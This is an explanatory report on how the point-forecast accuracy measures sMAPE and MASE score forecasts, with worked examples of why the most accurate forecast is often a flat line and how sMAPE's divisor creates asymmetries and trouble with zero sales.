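# sMAPE, MASE and the shape of a time series: what point-accuracy measures reward in a forecast

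## How point forecasts are made and how sMAPE and MASE score them

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) and the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) are scores for comparing forecasting methods across many time series. A time series is a sequence of observations at regular intervals, such as a shop's weekly sales, a country's yearly oil output, or the daily close of a stock index. Both scores are averages based on the gap between the forecast and the outcome, measured separately in each period. A forecast that is nearly a straight line can score better than one that rises and falls the way the series does. Forecasters disagree about whether this is a fault in the scores or a natural consequence of measuring accuracy when the future is uncertain.

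### From a series to a forecast

Every forecast has an origin, the last observation the forecaster could use, and a horizon, the number of periods ahead it reaches. To test a method, an analyst holds back the end of a series, fits the method to the rest, and compares the forecasts with the held-out values. The analyst can do this once, from a fixed origin, or many times, rolling the origin forward and forecasting again each time. Hewamalage and colleagues (2022) describe both set-ups and note that the choice between them is contested.

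The choice between a fixed and a rolling origin also affects how a chart of the forecasts looks. From a fixed origin, the forecasts for the next twelve months form a single path. With a rolling origin, a chart of one-month-ahead forecasts joins the first points of twelve separate forecasts, each made with one more observation than the last. That line can wiggle even if the forecasts from each origin are flat. In this report, a forecast's shape means the shape of the path from a single origin.

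A point forecast gives one number for each future period. A predictive distribution gives the probabilities of all the values a future observation might take, so it also shows how uncertain the forecast is. The statistician Rob Hyndman explains in *Flat forecasts* (2012), a post on his blog Hyndsight, that a point forecast is usually the mean of the future observation's distribution, given the past observations. sMAPE and MASE score only the point forecast.

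Suppose a shop has sold 20, 24, 22, 26, 24 and 28 units in the last six weeks, and the owner wants a forecast for the next three. The naive forecast repeats the last observation, which gives 28 for each week. The historical mean gives 24 for each week.

The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same season of the last observed cycle, so the forecast for next February is last February's figure. The seasonal period, m, is the number of periods in a cycle, which is 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern and 4 for quarterly data. *Some simple forecasting methods*, part of a forecasting textbook, defines the forecast for h periods after the last observation T as the value from period T + h − km, where k is the smallest number of whole cycles that reaches back into the observed data. The shop's sales alternate between weaker and stronger weeks, so an owner who believed in a two-week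 cycle would set m = 2 and forecast 24, 28, 24.

Simple exponential smoothing lies between the historical mean, which gives every past observation the same weight, and the naive forecast, which gives the last one all of it. The method keeps a running level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation:

```
level(t) = α × y(t) + (1 − α) × level(t−1)
```

Here y(t) is the observation in period t, and the smoothing parameter α lies between 0 and 1. The level is a weighted average of the whole history, with weights that shrink by a constant factor with each step into the past. The last three observations have weights of 0.8, 0.16 and 0.032 when α = 0.8, and 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128 when α = 0.2. Software normally picks α and the starting level by minimising the squared one-step errors on the past data. The final level is the forecast for every later period. For the shop, an α of 0.5 and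 a starting level of 20 give a final level of 26, so the forecast is 26, 26, 26.

*Simple exponential smoothing*, from the same textbook, applies the method to Saudi Arabia's oil production, which moved between about 457 and 550 million tonnes a year from 2008 to 2013. The forecast is 542.68 million tonnes for 2014 and for each year after it, which can look odd next to data that varied this much. The textbook says flat forecasts like this suit only series without a trend or a seasonal pattern.

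The naive forecast, the historical mean and simple exponential smoothing all produce a horizontal line. The drift method extends the straight line from the first observation through the last, so its forecast has a slope. Of these simple methods, only the seasonal naive forecast goes up and down. Hyndman wrote in 2012 that about once a week someone reported a bug in the R package because its forecasts were the same for all horizons. This was not a bug, because when a series has no trend, no seasonality and too little other structure, its future values can all have the same mean.

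Analysts use these simple methods mainly as benchmarks, and they are harder to beat than they look. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter in a textbook on demand forecasting, cites Steve Morlidge's study of several businesses, in which half of the forecasts did no better than the naive one.

### MAE, MSE and MAPE

Write A for the outcome and F for the forecast in each of the h periods of the horizon. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE) are then

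```
MAE = (1/h) × Σ |A − F|
MSE = (1/h) × Σ (A − F)²
```

where Σ stands for the sum over the h periods and the vertical bars drop the minus sign.

*Error measures*, another chapter of the demand-forecasting textbook, compares two forecasts of a product whose demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. A constant forecast of 11 misses by 1 every month, so its MAE and MSE are both 1. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is half a unit too low every month, so its MAE is 0.5 and its MSE is 0.25. The alternating forecast scores better on both measures, even though it is biased and the constant one is not. If one month's demand changes from 10 to 20, the alternating forecast still has the lower MAE (1.5 against 1.8), but the constant forecast has the lower MSE (9 against 11.25), because squaring gives the one large miss more weight. *Error measures* argues that the better of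 the two original forecasts is the one that leads to better decisions about stock.

MAE and MSE have a practical drawback for anyone with many series to forecast: they depend on the units and size of the data. An MAE of 15 is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 a month and poor for one that sells 30. If an analyst simply averages the MAEs of both products, the large one will dominate the result. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) removes the scale by dividing each error by the outcome:

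```
MAPE = (100/h) × Σ |A − F| / |A|
```

MAPE is easy to explain to a manager, and it was the main measure in the M-competition of 1982, the first of several public contests in which researchers compared forecasting methods on a large collection of time series. But MAPE divides each error by the actual outcome, so it is undefined when an outcome is zero, and a small error can produce an enormous percentage when the outcome is close to zero.

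MAPE is also lopsided. Spyros Makridakis, who organised the M-competitions, gave the example of an outcome of 150 and a forecast of 100, which is an error of 33%. If the two numbers are swapped, the error is 50%, although the forecast is still off by 50 units. A forecaster who wants a low MAPE therefore has a reason to aim low. *Error measures* illustrates this incentive with a fair die, whose average roll is 3.5. Always forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%, compared with 61% for always forecasting 3 and 52% for always forecasting 2.

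### sMAPE and its several definitions

The remedy behind sMAPE is to divide each error by the average size of the outcome and the forecast:

```
sMAPE = (100/h) × Σ |A − F| / ((|A| + |F|) / 2)
```

In Makridakis's example the error is now 50/125, or 40%, whichever of the two numbers is the forecast, which is why sMAPE is called symmetric. It is still asymmetric in other ways, and zeros still cause problems.

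Several formulas go by this name, and Hyndman traced their history in *Errors on percentage errors*, another Hyndsight post. Scott Armstrong published the first in 1985 as the "adjusted MAPE", without absolute values in the divisor. In 1986, Benito Flores proposed a measure equal to half of Armstrong's. Makridakis introduced the name "symmetric MAPE" in 1993 for a formula close to Armstrong's, without crediting him. The 2000 report on the M3-competition again used a divisor without absolute values. The formula above, apart from the factor of 100, comes from a 2004 working paper by Chen and Yang.

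| Version | Divisor of the absolute error | Range if all values are positive | Range in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985) and M3 (2000) | half of (A + F) | 0 to 200 | unlimited, and can be negative |
| Flores (1986) | A + F | 0 to 100 | unlimited, and can be negative |
| Makridakis (1993) | half of (A + F), sign dropped | 0 to 200 | 0 upwards, without limit |
| Chen and Yang (2004) | half of (size of A plus size of F) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

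Armstrong's formula can give a negative absolute percentage error because its divisor lacks absolute values. If the outcome is 3 and the forecast is −5, the absolute error is 8 and half the sum is −1, so the formula gives −800%. The version with absolute values in the divisor gives 200%.

On positive data, the versions of sMAPE differ only in scale. The scale matters when comparing published figures, since 10% on the 0-to-100 scale is 20% on the 0-to-200 scale. All the data in the M3-competition were positive, but some of the forecasts were negative. Hyndman tried the different definitions on the M3 forecasts, and none reproduced the published results.

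The argument over sMAPE has gone on for forty years. Foresight, a journal for forecasting practitioners, ran a special feature on the measure in 2025, with a history by Hyndman, a proposal by Slawek Smyl for a modified version that handles sparse data better, and a commentary by Stephan Kolassa. In *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, Kolassa (2026) concluded that the measure is "either unnecessary or dangerous". Habit is a big reason it is still used. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, from the textbook that covers the simple methods, includes sMAPE only because it is widely used.

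### Why Hyndman and Koehler proposed MASE

Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed MASE in a 2005 working paper because they wanted a measure that would not fail on ordinary data. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) published the argument a year later. It recommended none of the measures from the M-competition or the M3-competition, and used three real series to make the case.

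The first series was N0472 from the M3-competition. The second was the monthly log returns on Walt Disney shares, which include negative values and exact zeros. The third was the monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers, so some months had no sales. They applied four methods to each series: the historical mean, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing, and Holt's method, which adds a trend to exponential smoothing. They then computed the measures that earlier authors had recommended, on both the past data and a hold-out period.

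Many of the results were infinite or undefined. Zeros in the Disney and lubricant series caused the percentage errors to fail, and sMAPE, in the version without absolute values, was sometimes negative. Some of the older measures failed on N0472 for a different reason. They divide each error by the error of the naive forecast in the same period, which is zero when consecutive observations have the same value, as some do in this series. Hyndman and Koehler stressed that sales data often contain zeros, many series go negative, and repeated values are common. Of the measures they tabulated, only MASE worked for all three series.

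When the error is defined as outcome minus forecast, MAPE penalizes negative errors, where the forecast is too high, more heavily than positive ones. They wrote the reverse in their paper, a mistake Hyndman later pointed out.

MASE avoids dividing by single outcomes. Its divisor is one number for the whole series, the average error that a naive forecast would have made on the past data. For a history y(1), …, y(T),

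```
MASE = MAE / Q

Q = (1/(T − m)) × Σ |y(t) − y(t−m)|,   for t = m+1, …, T
```

With m = 1, Q is the average absolute change from one observation to the next. Hyndman and Koehler used this scale for the M3 data. For seasonal data, analysts often set m to the length of the cycle, which makes Q the average absolute error of a seasonal naive forecast. Q is zero only if every past value equals the one m periods before it.

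MASE depends on the choice of m. The shop's sales changed by an average of 3.2 units from week to week but only 2 units over two weeks, so any forecast for the shop has a MASE 1.6 times as high with m = 2 as with m = 1. Some analysts compute Q from the held-out period, which *Error measures* calls a common miscalculation that yields a different but defensible measure.

A MASE of 1 means that the forecast errors were as large, on average, as the errors of one-step naive forecasts on the past data. The numerator usually covers forecasts several periods ahead, while the divisor, with m = 1, covers only one, so a method can score above 1 and still beat the naive forecast over the same horizon. In a 2011 comparison by George Athanasopoulos and colleagues, methods that *Error measures* counts as sophisticated and competitive had a MASE of 1.38 for monthly data, 1.43 for quarterly and 2.28 for yearly.

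### One calculation in full

The shop's weekly sales so far are 20, 24, 22, 26, 24 and 28 units. The absolute changes from week to week are 4, 2, 4, 2 and 4, so their mean is Q = 16/5 = 3.2. The owner uses the naive forecast, which is 28 for each of the next three weeks, and then sells 26, 30 and 28.

| Week | Outcome | Forecast | Absolute error | Average of outcome and forecast | Error as a share of that average |
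|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26 | 28 | 2 | 27 | 7.4% |
| 8 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 29 | 6.9% |
| 9 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0% |
| Mean | | | 1.33 | | 4.8% |

The MAE is 4/3, or 1.33. Dividing it by 3.2 gives a MASE of 0.42. The sMAPE is the mean of the last column, 4.8%.

The seasonal naive forecast for the same weeks was 24, 28, 24. It goes up and then down, as sales did, but it misses by 2, 2 and 4 units. Its MASE, with the same divisor of 3.2, is 0.83 and its sMAPE is 10.1%, both about twice the flat line's. The forecast was too low because sales had been rising slowly from one cycle to the next. The same pattern two units higher, 26, 30, 26, would have missed only the last week and easily beaten the flat line, with a MASE of 0.21 and an sMAPE of 2.5%. Matching the shape of sales can improve these scores, but only by bringing the forecast closer to the outcome in particular weeks.

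Nothing else about shape can affect either score, because both formulas add up one term per period and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If the three weeks in the table are shuffled, with each forecast kept beside its outcome, the MASE is still 0.42 and the sMAPE still 4.8%. The divisor of MASE depends on the order of the past observations, but it is the same for every forecast of the series.

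Suppose one product's demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months, while another's stays at 10 for five months and then steps up to 12 for five. A flat forecast of 11 gets the same sMAPE for both and, if the history is the same, the same MASE, although the two patterns would look quite different to a manager planning deliveries.

Peaks and turning points exist only in the order of the periods. Some users clearly want to see them. Hyndman describes a consultant who sometimes added random noise to forecasts so that clients would stop questioning the flat lines, and who accepted the larger error that resulted. Random noise contains no information about the future, but a forecast of a real peak might, even if it places the peak a week early. Such a forecast may have value that period-by-period errors do not measure, or the flat line with the smaller error may simply be the better forecast.

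## Theory: why the most accurate forecast is often flatter than the series

A forecaster has to choose one number for each period before knowing which of many possible outcomes will occur. Error measures penalize the distance between that number and the outcome, so the safest choice is somewhere in the middle of the possible outcomes. If that middle value is about the same in every forecast period, the best forecast is a flat line, even when the forecaster knows the series will move.

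### The mean for squared error, the median for absolute error

Suppose the shop owner believes that next week's sales are equally likely to be 20, 22, 24, 26 or 38 units. The mean of these outcomes is 26 and the median is 24. A forecast of 26 has an expected squared error of 40, compared with 44 for a forecast of 24. But the forecast of 24 has the lower expected absolute error, at 4.4 units compared with 4.8 for 26.

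The result for squared error holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Let Y be the outcome, f the forecast, and μ the conditional mean, which is the mean of Y given everything known at the time of forecasting. The error Y − f is the sum of Y − μ, which averages zero, and μ − f, which is a fixed number. Squaring the sum and averaging gives

```
expected squared error = Var(Y) + (μ − f)²
```

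because the cross term also averages zero. The forecaster cannot change Var(Y), the variance of the outcome. The second term disappears only when f = μ. In the shop, Var(Y) is 40, and a forecast of 24 adds 2² = 4.

Raising the forecast by a small step increases the absolute error by that step if the outcome is below the forecast and reduces it by that step if the outcome is above. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected absolute error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above the forecast than below it, and lowering the forecast does so in the opposite case. At the median, neither change reduces the expected error. Moving an extreme outcome farther out doesn't change the median. If the 38 were 380, the median would still be 24, but the mean would rise to 94.4.

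MASE divides the MAE by a number fixed before the forecast begins, so the conditional median minimises both. sMAPE has the forecast in its divisor, which makes its best forecast harder to find. Kolassa, in a section of the multi-author review *Forecasting* (2020), notes that this forecast has no name and that an analyst has to search for it numerically. When the predictive distribution is symmetric, the mean and the median coincide, so the same forecast is best for MSE, MAE and MASE.

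The same argument holds over a longer horizon. Each of these scores is a sum with one term per period, so a forecaster can minimise each term separately. Under squared error, the best twelve-month forecast is the conditional mean for each month, and the resulting path need not resemble one the series might take.

### Matching the score to the question

A forecaster asked only for "a forecast" does not know whether to give the mean, the median or something else. Gneiting (2009) showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (published in the Journal of the American Statistical Association in 2011) that comparisons of forecasts can go badly wrong when the score does not match what the forecasters were asked for.

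The demonstration used a simulated asset whose daily value was usually small and occasionally very large, with calm and turbulent spells. Three forecasters each made 100,000 predictions of the next day's value. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and always predicted the true conditional mean. The "optimist" always predicted 5, and the "pessimist" 0.05.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
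|---|---|---|
| Statistician (conditional mean) | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist (always 5) | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist (always 0.05) | 7.61 | 0.96 |

On absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, who knew the true process. The pessimist's constant, which was close to zero, did well because the values were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean. It won only because the statistician forecast the conditional mean, which was not the best forecast under absolute error. Gneiting added a fourth forecaster, who knew which score would apply and gave the conditional median. This forecast was 0.455 times the statistician's, so it still rose and fell with the market's volatility, and it beat both of the others with a mean absolute error of 0.86.

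Gneiting proposed two ways to avoid this. The person commissioning the forecast can announce the score in advance, so that the forecaster can work out which forecast should score best. Or they can ask for a particular feature of the predictive distribution, such as its mean, and use a score that is consistent for that feature. A score is consistent for the mean if reporting the mean gives an expected score at least as good as reporting any other number. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error is consistent for the median.

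Common practice was less strict. Gneiting counted 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the International Journal of Forecasting that compared forecasts by an average score. Squared error appeared in 21, absolute error in 10 and absolute percentage error in 8, and many papers used several measures. Fitting a model can also introduce a mismatch. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) criticises papers that fit only their own method by absolute error, fit every competitor by squared error, and then compare them all by MAE. The competitors are then fitted to forecast the mean, although MAE rewards forecasts of the median.

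Kolassa applied the argument to forecasting competitions in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), an invited commentary on the M4 competition. M4 covered 100,000 series and ranked methods by a combination of sMAPE and MASE. Kolassa argues that a point forecast summarizes a predictive distribution in one number, though the forecaster may never have written that distribution down, and that different measures reward different summaries. In *Forecasting*, Kolassa concludes that it usually makes no sense to judge one point forecast by several measures.

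The best forecast can differ widely between error measures. For the moderately skewed gamma distribution in Kolassa's later commentary, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), the best forecast is 2 under MSE, 1.678 under MAE or MASE, and 0.693 under MAPE.

Kolassa wanted competition entrants to submit full predictive distributions. The M4 organisers replied that they might instead ask for prediction intervals at several confidence levels in a future competition, according to *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings* (Egrioglu and Fildes, 2020). Makridakis had considered full distributions before M4 began, but said in a reply posted by Hyndman (*M4 Forecasting Competition*) that requiring them would have excluded more than 95% of the methods.

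Some forecasters doubt that the mismatch matters much. *Forecasting and loss functions* argued that a single forecast has too many uses for one measure to match them all, and that there was little evidence that matching would change how methods compare. This is compatible with Gneiting's result. If every method in a competition aims at the mean, scoring them all by absolute error may penalize them about equally and leave their ranking unchanged, even though each forecast is at the wrong level for that score.

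The choice of measure affects the level of the best forecast more than its flatness. In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) plots a series of random values from a known log-normal distribution, with many small values and a few high spikes. The best forecast is about 4.5 under MSE, 2.5 under MAE and 1 under MAPE. All three forecasts are horizontal lines because the past values contain no information about when the next spike will come.

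### How much of the series a forecast can follow

The conditional mean has to vary less than the series unless the future is perfectly predictable. Write each outcome as the forecast plus a surprise. If the forecast is the conditional mean, the surprise averages zero whether the forecast is high or low, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

```
Var(series) = Var(forecast) + Var(surprise)
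```

These variances are taken across many forecasts made the same number of periods ahead, for a series whose overall variance is stable. Var(forecast) is the predictable part of the series' variance. If that part is 20% of the total, the forecasts have √0.20, or 45%, of the standard deviation of the series. Capturing half of the variance is very good for many business series, but even then the forecasts have only 71% of the standard deviation.

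A similar result applies to a single path, which is what people see on a chart. Take one forecast origin and measure how much the outcomes over the next twelve months vary around their own twelve-month average. Then

```
expected variance of outcomes along the path
    = variance of the forecasts along the path
    + expected variance of the surprises along the path
```

On average the outcomes will be rougher than the forecasts, though a single year may turn out smoother. The calculation does not require the series to have a stable variance, and its only assumption about the forecasting method is that the forecasts are conditional means. A forecast path that regularly moves as much as the outcomes is therefore a warning sign, unless its errors are tiny.

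### Four kinds of series

How flat the best forecast is depends on how the series' future values relate to its past ones. In the four models below, each period has an unpredictable shock, e, with mean zero and variance σ².

With independent noise, each observation is a fixed mean plus a new shock, and past observations don't help predict future shocks. The conditional mean is therefore the fixed mean at every horizon.

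In a random walk, each observation equals the last one plus a shock. The value h periods from now is today's value plus h shocks that all average zero, so the conditional mean at every horizon is today's value, which is the naive forecast. If the shocks have a nonzero average, the forecast becomes a sloping straight line.

Simple exponential smoothing gives conditional means for a series with a slowly wandering level. Each observation is the previous level plus a shock, and a fraction α of the shock stays in the level:

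```
y(t)     = level(t−1) + e(t)
level(t) = level(t−1) + α × e(t)
```

Substituting the first line into the second gives the smoothing formula that produced the shop's final level of 26. Every future observation is that final level plus shocks that average zero, so the conditional mean equals the final level at every horizon.

Hyndsight lists these three models as cases with flat forecasts. A first-order autoregression behaves a little differently. Each period's deviation from the mean is a fraction φ of the previous period's deviation, plus a shock. If all future shocks are set to their average of zero, today's deviation shrinks to φ^h of its size after h periods.

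Suppose φ is 0.8, the mean is 100 and today's value is 110. The forecasts for the next five periods are 108, 106.4, 105.1, 104.1 and 103.3. About a third of today's deviation is left after five steps, and about a tenth after ten. The real series will keep moving above and below 100, but the forecast is a smooth curve that approaches 100 without crossing it.

| Series | Best forecast h periods ahead | Variance of its error |
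|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | the mean | σ² |
| Random walk | the last observation | hσ² |
| Wandering level (simple exponential smoothing) | the final level | (1 + (h − 1)α²)σ² |
| First-order autoregression | the mean + φ^h × today's deviation | σ²(1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²) |

In the autoregression with φ = 0.8, the predictable part is 64% of the variance one period ahead, but only 11% at five periods, where the forecasts have a third of the standard deviation of the series. The table also shows that a point forecast leaves out its own uncertainty. The forecast for a random walk is a flat line, although the variance of its error is twelve times as large in month 12 as in month 1.

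### What it costs to look realistic

A forecaster can always make a forecast more variable by submitting a simulated future. Suppose a series is independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. A flat forecast at the mean has an average absolute error of 0.80σ. If the forecaster instead submits random draws from the same distribution, the error in each period is the difference between two independent draws. This difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so the average absolute error rises to 1.13σ.

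The average absolute change between consecutive observations is also 1.13σ, because they are independent draws. This is the divisor of MASE when m = 1 and the history is long. The flat forecast at the mean therefore has an expected MASE of 0.80/1.13, or about 0.71, and the realistic-looking forecast has an expected MASE of about 1. The realistic-looking forecast's expected absolute error is √2 times as large as the flat forecast's, or about 41% higher, and its expected squared error is double.

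The naive forecast for this series also has an expected MASE of about 1. It is flat, but its level is the last observation, which is another random draw. A flat forecast is accurate here only if it is at the right level.

We can use these numbers to estimate how much accuracy the consultant in Hyndman's Hyndsight post lost by adding random noise to forecasts. Hyndman did not say how much noise the consultant added, but if its standard deviation had been half that of the forecast errors, it would have raised a squared-error score by 25% and, with normal errors, an absolute-error score by 12%. The clients would have received a more believable chart with no more information than the flat one.

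For any series with a finite variance, not just independent noise, a sample path from a correct predictive distribution has twice the expected squared error of the conditional mean, because the path and the outcome each contribute the same unpredictable variance. But if the series is predictable enough, a sample path can beat a flat line at the long-run mean, because it contains the predictable movements that the flat line leaves out.

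A forecaster with a weak signal might exaggerate it until the forecasts vary as much as the series. If p is the predictable share of the variance, these forecasts have a correlation of √p with the outcomes and an expected squared error of 2(1 − √p) times the variance of the series. The table compares the options for a series with a variance of 1.

| Predictable share of the variance | Conditional mean | Flat line at the long-run mean | Signal stretched to full size | Random sample path |
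|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 1 | 1.55 | 1.90 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

With 20% of the variance predictable, the stretched forecast does worse than a flat line even though it rises and falls at the right times more often than not. It breaks even with the flat line at 25%, and the sample path does so at 50%. When 80% is predictable, the flat line has five times the squared error of the conditional mean, and even the sample path easily beats it. Whether a forecast that rises and falls should lose to a flat one therefore depends on how predictable the series is, which can't be judged from how much the past data varied.

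### Judging forecasts by eye

Hewamalage and colleagues argue that a forecast's visual appeal is a poor criterion for judging it, and so is the chance that something like it will happen. They criticize papers that plot forecasts against outcomes for a few series and present the plots as proof that a method works, without a simple benchmark or a meaningful error measure.

Their main illustration is a simulated random walk, for which the naive forecast is the best possible by construction. When they plot this forecast from a fixed origin, it is a horizontal line that soon diverges from the data. When they use a rolling origin, the same method produces a jagged line that follows the series closely and looks impressive.

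The rolling naive forecast is the series shifted one period to the right. Where the series is steep, the two lines are close together horizontally, and Hewamalage and colleagues write that "our eyes are deceived by the smaller horizontal distances", when the error is the vertical distance. If sales jump from 100 to 120 in a week, the naive forecast for that week is 20 too low, although on the chart it appears to have caught the jump a week late. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest plotting outcomes against forecasts in a scatter plot, which avoids the illusion because it has no time axis.

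The two charts also differ partly because their forecast horizons differ. For a random walk with normal shocks and a long history, one-step naive forecasts have an expected MASE of 1. Naive forecasts for the next twelve periods from a single origin have an average expected MASE of 2.44, because the later periods are much further from the origin. A reader who compares a rolling chart of one method with a fixed-origin chart of another may only be seeing the effect of the longer horizon.

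In another of their figures, several machine-learning models produce forecasts that look much like the naive one for a simulated series of the same kind. By design, the series contains nothing more to predict, so any model that beats the naive forecast on it does so by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues say that stock prices, wind speed and wind power are often close to random walks, and that improvements over the naive forecast tend to be small on such series.

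The authors chose the process themselves, so the figure proves that a flat forecast can look wrong and still be the best available. Nobody knows the process behind real data, so the figure cannot prove this of a flat forecast for a real series. The authors still consider plots useful for sanity checks, and such a check can catch a missing seasonal pattern.

### Where the defence of flat forecasts stops

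The theory supports forecasting the conditional mean, which is flat only if the information available is the same for every future period. The conditional mean of a series with a trend rises or falls, and that of a seasonal series goes up and down. Ice cream sales will be higher in July than in January, and a model that gives one number for both has failed, even if its average error is small. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore want forecasts of seasonal series compared with the seasonal naive forecast, and they criticise papers that use non-seasonal benchmarks for long forecasts of seasonal data.

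The best forecast also depends on what information the model is given. Suppose the shop's owner has planned a promotion for the third week, and promotions usually add 10 units. The best forecast from the sales history alone is 26, 26, 26, but with the promotion included it is 26, 26, 36. The flat forecast may be the best the software could produce from the data it received, but the owner, who knows about the promotion, would be wrong to use it.

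A forecast can also be flat because the model missed a real pattern. SAS's *How do I explain a flat line forecast to senior management* (2019) notes that simple methods often give flat lines when something has disrupted the trend or seasonality, as well as when none is detectable. The forecasting company Lokad explains in a blog post that customers who complain of flat forecasts often have very short sales histories, perhaps three months, or very sparse ones. With so little data, a model that gave each future month a different value would be less reliable.

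Lokad's point follows from estimation error. Suppose a monthly series has a stable seasonal pattern, independent noise with variance σ², and n full years of history. Forecasting the next January from the average of past Januaries gives an estimation error with variance σ²/n. Averaging all 12n months reduces that variance to σ²/(12n) but ignores the seasonal pattern. Under squared error, the seasonal forecast is therefore more accurate only if the variance of the seasonal pattern exceeds 11/(12n) of the noise variance. That threshold is 46% with two years of data and 9% with ten. A flat line can be the more accurate forecast of a seasonal series, but only until the analyst has more data or can estimate the pattern from similar products.

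A path of conditional means has another limit, even when the model is right, because it gives the expected value in each period separately and many practical questions concern several periods together. Suppose the shop's supplier will run the promotion in one of the next three weeks, each equally likely. Ignoring other variation, sales will be 36 in one week and 26 in the other two. In every week, the conditional mean is 29.3 and the conditional median is 26. Both paths are flat, so neither shows the peak, even though it is certain to occur.

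The same problem arises without any promotion. On average, the highest of twelve months of independent normal noise is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the series has between six and seven turning points. The best point forecast is a flat line at the mean, with no peak or turning points. Someone who sized a warehouse to that forecast's highest point could expect to run out of space in about half of all months.

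Adding up forecasts can give the wrong total if the forecasts are medians, which MASE rewards. In Kolassa's gamma example, two products each have a median demand of 1.678. The medians sum to 3.356, but the median of the combined demand is 3.672 if the two are independent, 3.420 if they tend to rise together, and 3.828 if one tends to rise when the other falls. The separate forecasts are the same in all three cases, so a planner can't tell from them which total to plan for. The same problem arises when adding forecasts for two weeks of one product. Means do add up correctly, but a planner can't tell from them how likely the total is to be far from its mean.

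Answering questions about peaks, runs and turning points requires the joint distribution of all the periods. Forecasters usually represent it by a large set of sample paths, each showing one way the series might move. Florian Ziel, in another section of *Forecasting*, describes this practice as becoming standard for forecasts of several quantities at once. To estimate the highest monthly value of next year, the forecaster takes the highest value from each path and averages those values. Averaging the paths first would produce the flat line again.

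## Algebra: what sMAPE rewards and penalises

sMAPE has the forecast in its divisor, so a forecaster who raises a forecast changes both the error and the number that divides it. MAE and MSE have no such effect. Much of sMAPE's odd behaviour follows from this divisor, including the ways in which the score can hide whether a forecast has the right shape.

### High forecasts cost less than low ones

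In Makridakis's example, a forecast of 150 for an outcome of 100 scores 40%. A forecast of 50 misses by the same amount, but the divisor is now 75 instead of 125, so the score is 67%. For an outcome A and a miss of d units, with d no larger than A, the scores are

```
forecast too high:  200 × d / (2A + d)
forecast too low:   200 × d / (2A − d)
```

*Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) uses this comparison to show that sMAPE favours forecasting too high. Goodwin and Lawton had pointed out the asymmetry in 1999, as had Koehler in a 2001 commentary on the M3-competition. The asymmetry matters little when the errors are small. In an example from *Error measures*, a product sells 10 units, and forecasts of 9 and 11 score 10.5% and 9.5%.

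The name "symmetric" does fit if errors are measured as ratios. Write r for the forecast divided by the outcome. The score for one period is then

```
200 × |r − 1| / (r + 1)
```

which stays the same if r is replaced by 1/r. Forecasting twice the outcome and forecasting half of it both score 67%.

| Forecast as a multiple of the outcome | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
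| Score | 200% | 67% | 0% | 40% | 67% | 100% | 164% | 196% |

sMAPE also levels off as forecasts get worse. A forecast 100 times too high scores only 32 points more than one 10 times too high.

Whether ratios or differences matter more depends on what the forecast is for. A baker with 50 unsold loaves and one who turned away 50 customers have made errors of the same size, but the errors may have quite different costs, which neither formula includes. Hyndman wrote on Hyndsight that, for this reason, the arguments over symmetry did not seem particularly useful.

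It is also unclear how much the asymmetry affects people who forecast for a living. Patrick Bower, a supply-chain director, argued in an opinion piece in Foresight (2025) that the incentive is a myth, because few people in sales and marketing know how their company calculates accuracy. About twenty years earlier, a consulting team led by Bower had found that forecasts were too high in every business it studied, whichever measure the business used. Bower blamed the commercial teams' optimism.

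This is one consultant's recollection, but a plausible account of how people behave. A program that picks models by their sMAPE, however, responds to the asymmetry even if nobody in the company understands the formula. Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) makes the general point that choosing a model by an error measure imposes the properties of that measure on the forecasts.

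### When the outcome is zero

If nothing is sold, any positive forecast F has an error of F. The average of forecast and outcome is F/2, so the score is always 200%, and forecasts of 1 and 1,000 score the same. Only a forecast of exactly zero can do better, but the formula then gives 0/0, which the analyst has to either count as a perfect forecast or leave out.

This can hide a seasonal pattern completely. Suppose a shop sells 40 sledges in each of three winter months and none in the other nine. One forecaster predicts 41 for each winter month and 1 for each of the others. Another predicts 40 for every month. The flat forecast scores slightly better, with an sMAPE of 150.0% against 150.6% for the seasonal one, although it implies annual sales of 480 sledges when the shop sold 120. The MAE is 1 for the seasonal forecast and 30 for the flat one.

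The seasonal forecaster would have won easily by forecasting 0 instead of 1. Hewamalage and colleagues note that using sMAPE on intermittent series effectively requires a method that predicts exact zeros, such as a zero-inflated model, which assigns a separate probability to zero sales.

MAPE is no alternative for such data. It was undefined for every intermittent series in the simulations of *Foundation or Formula?* (2026).

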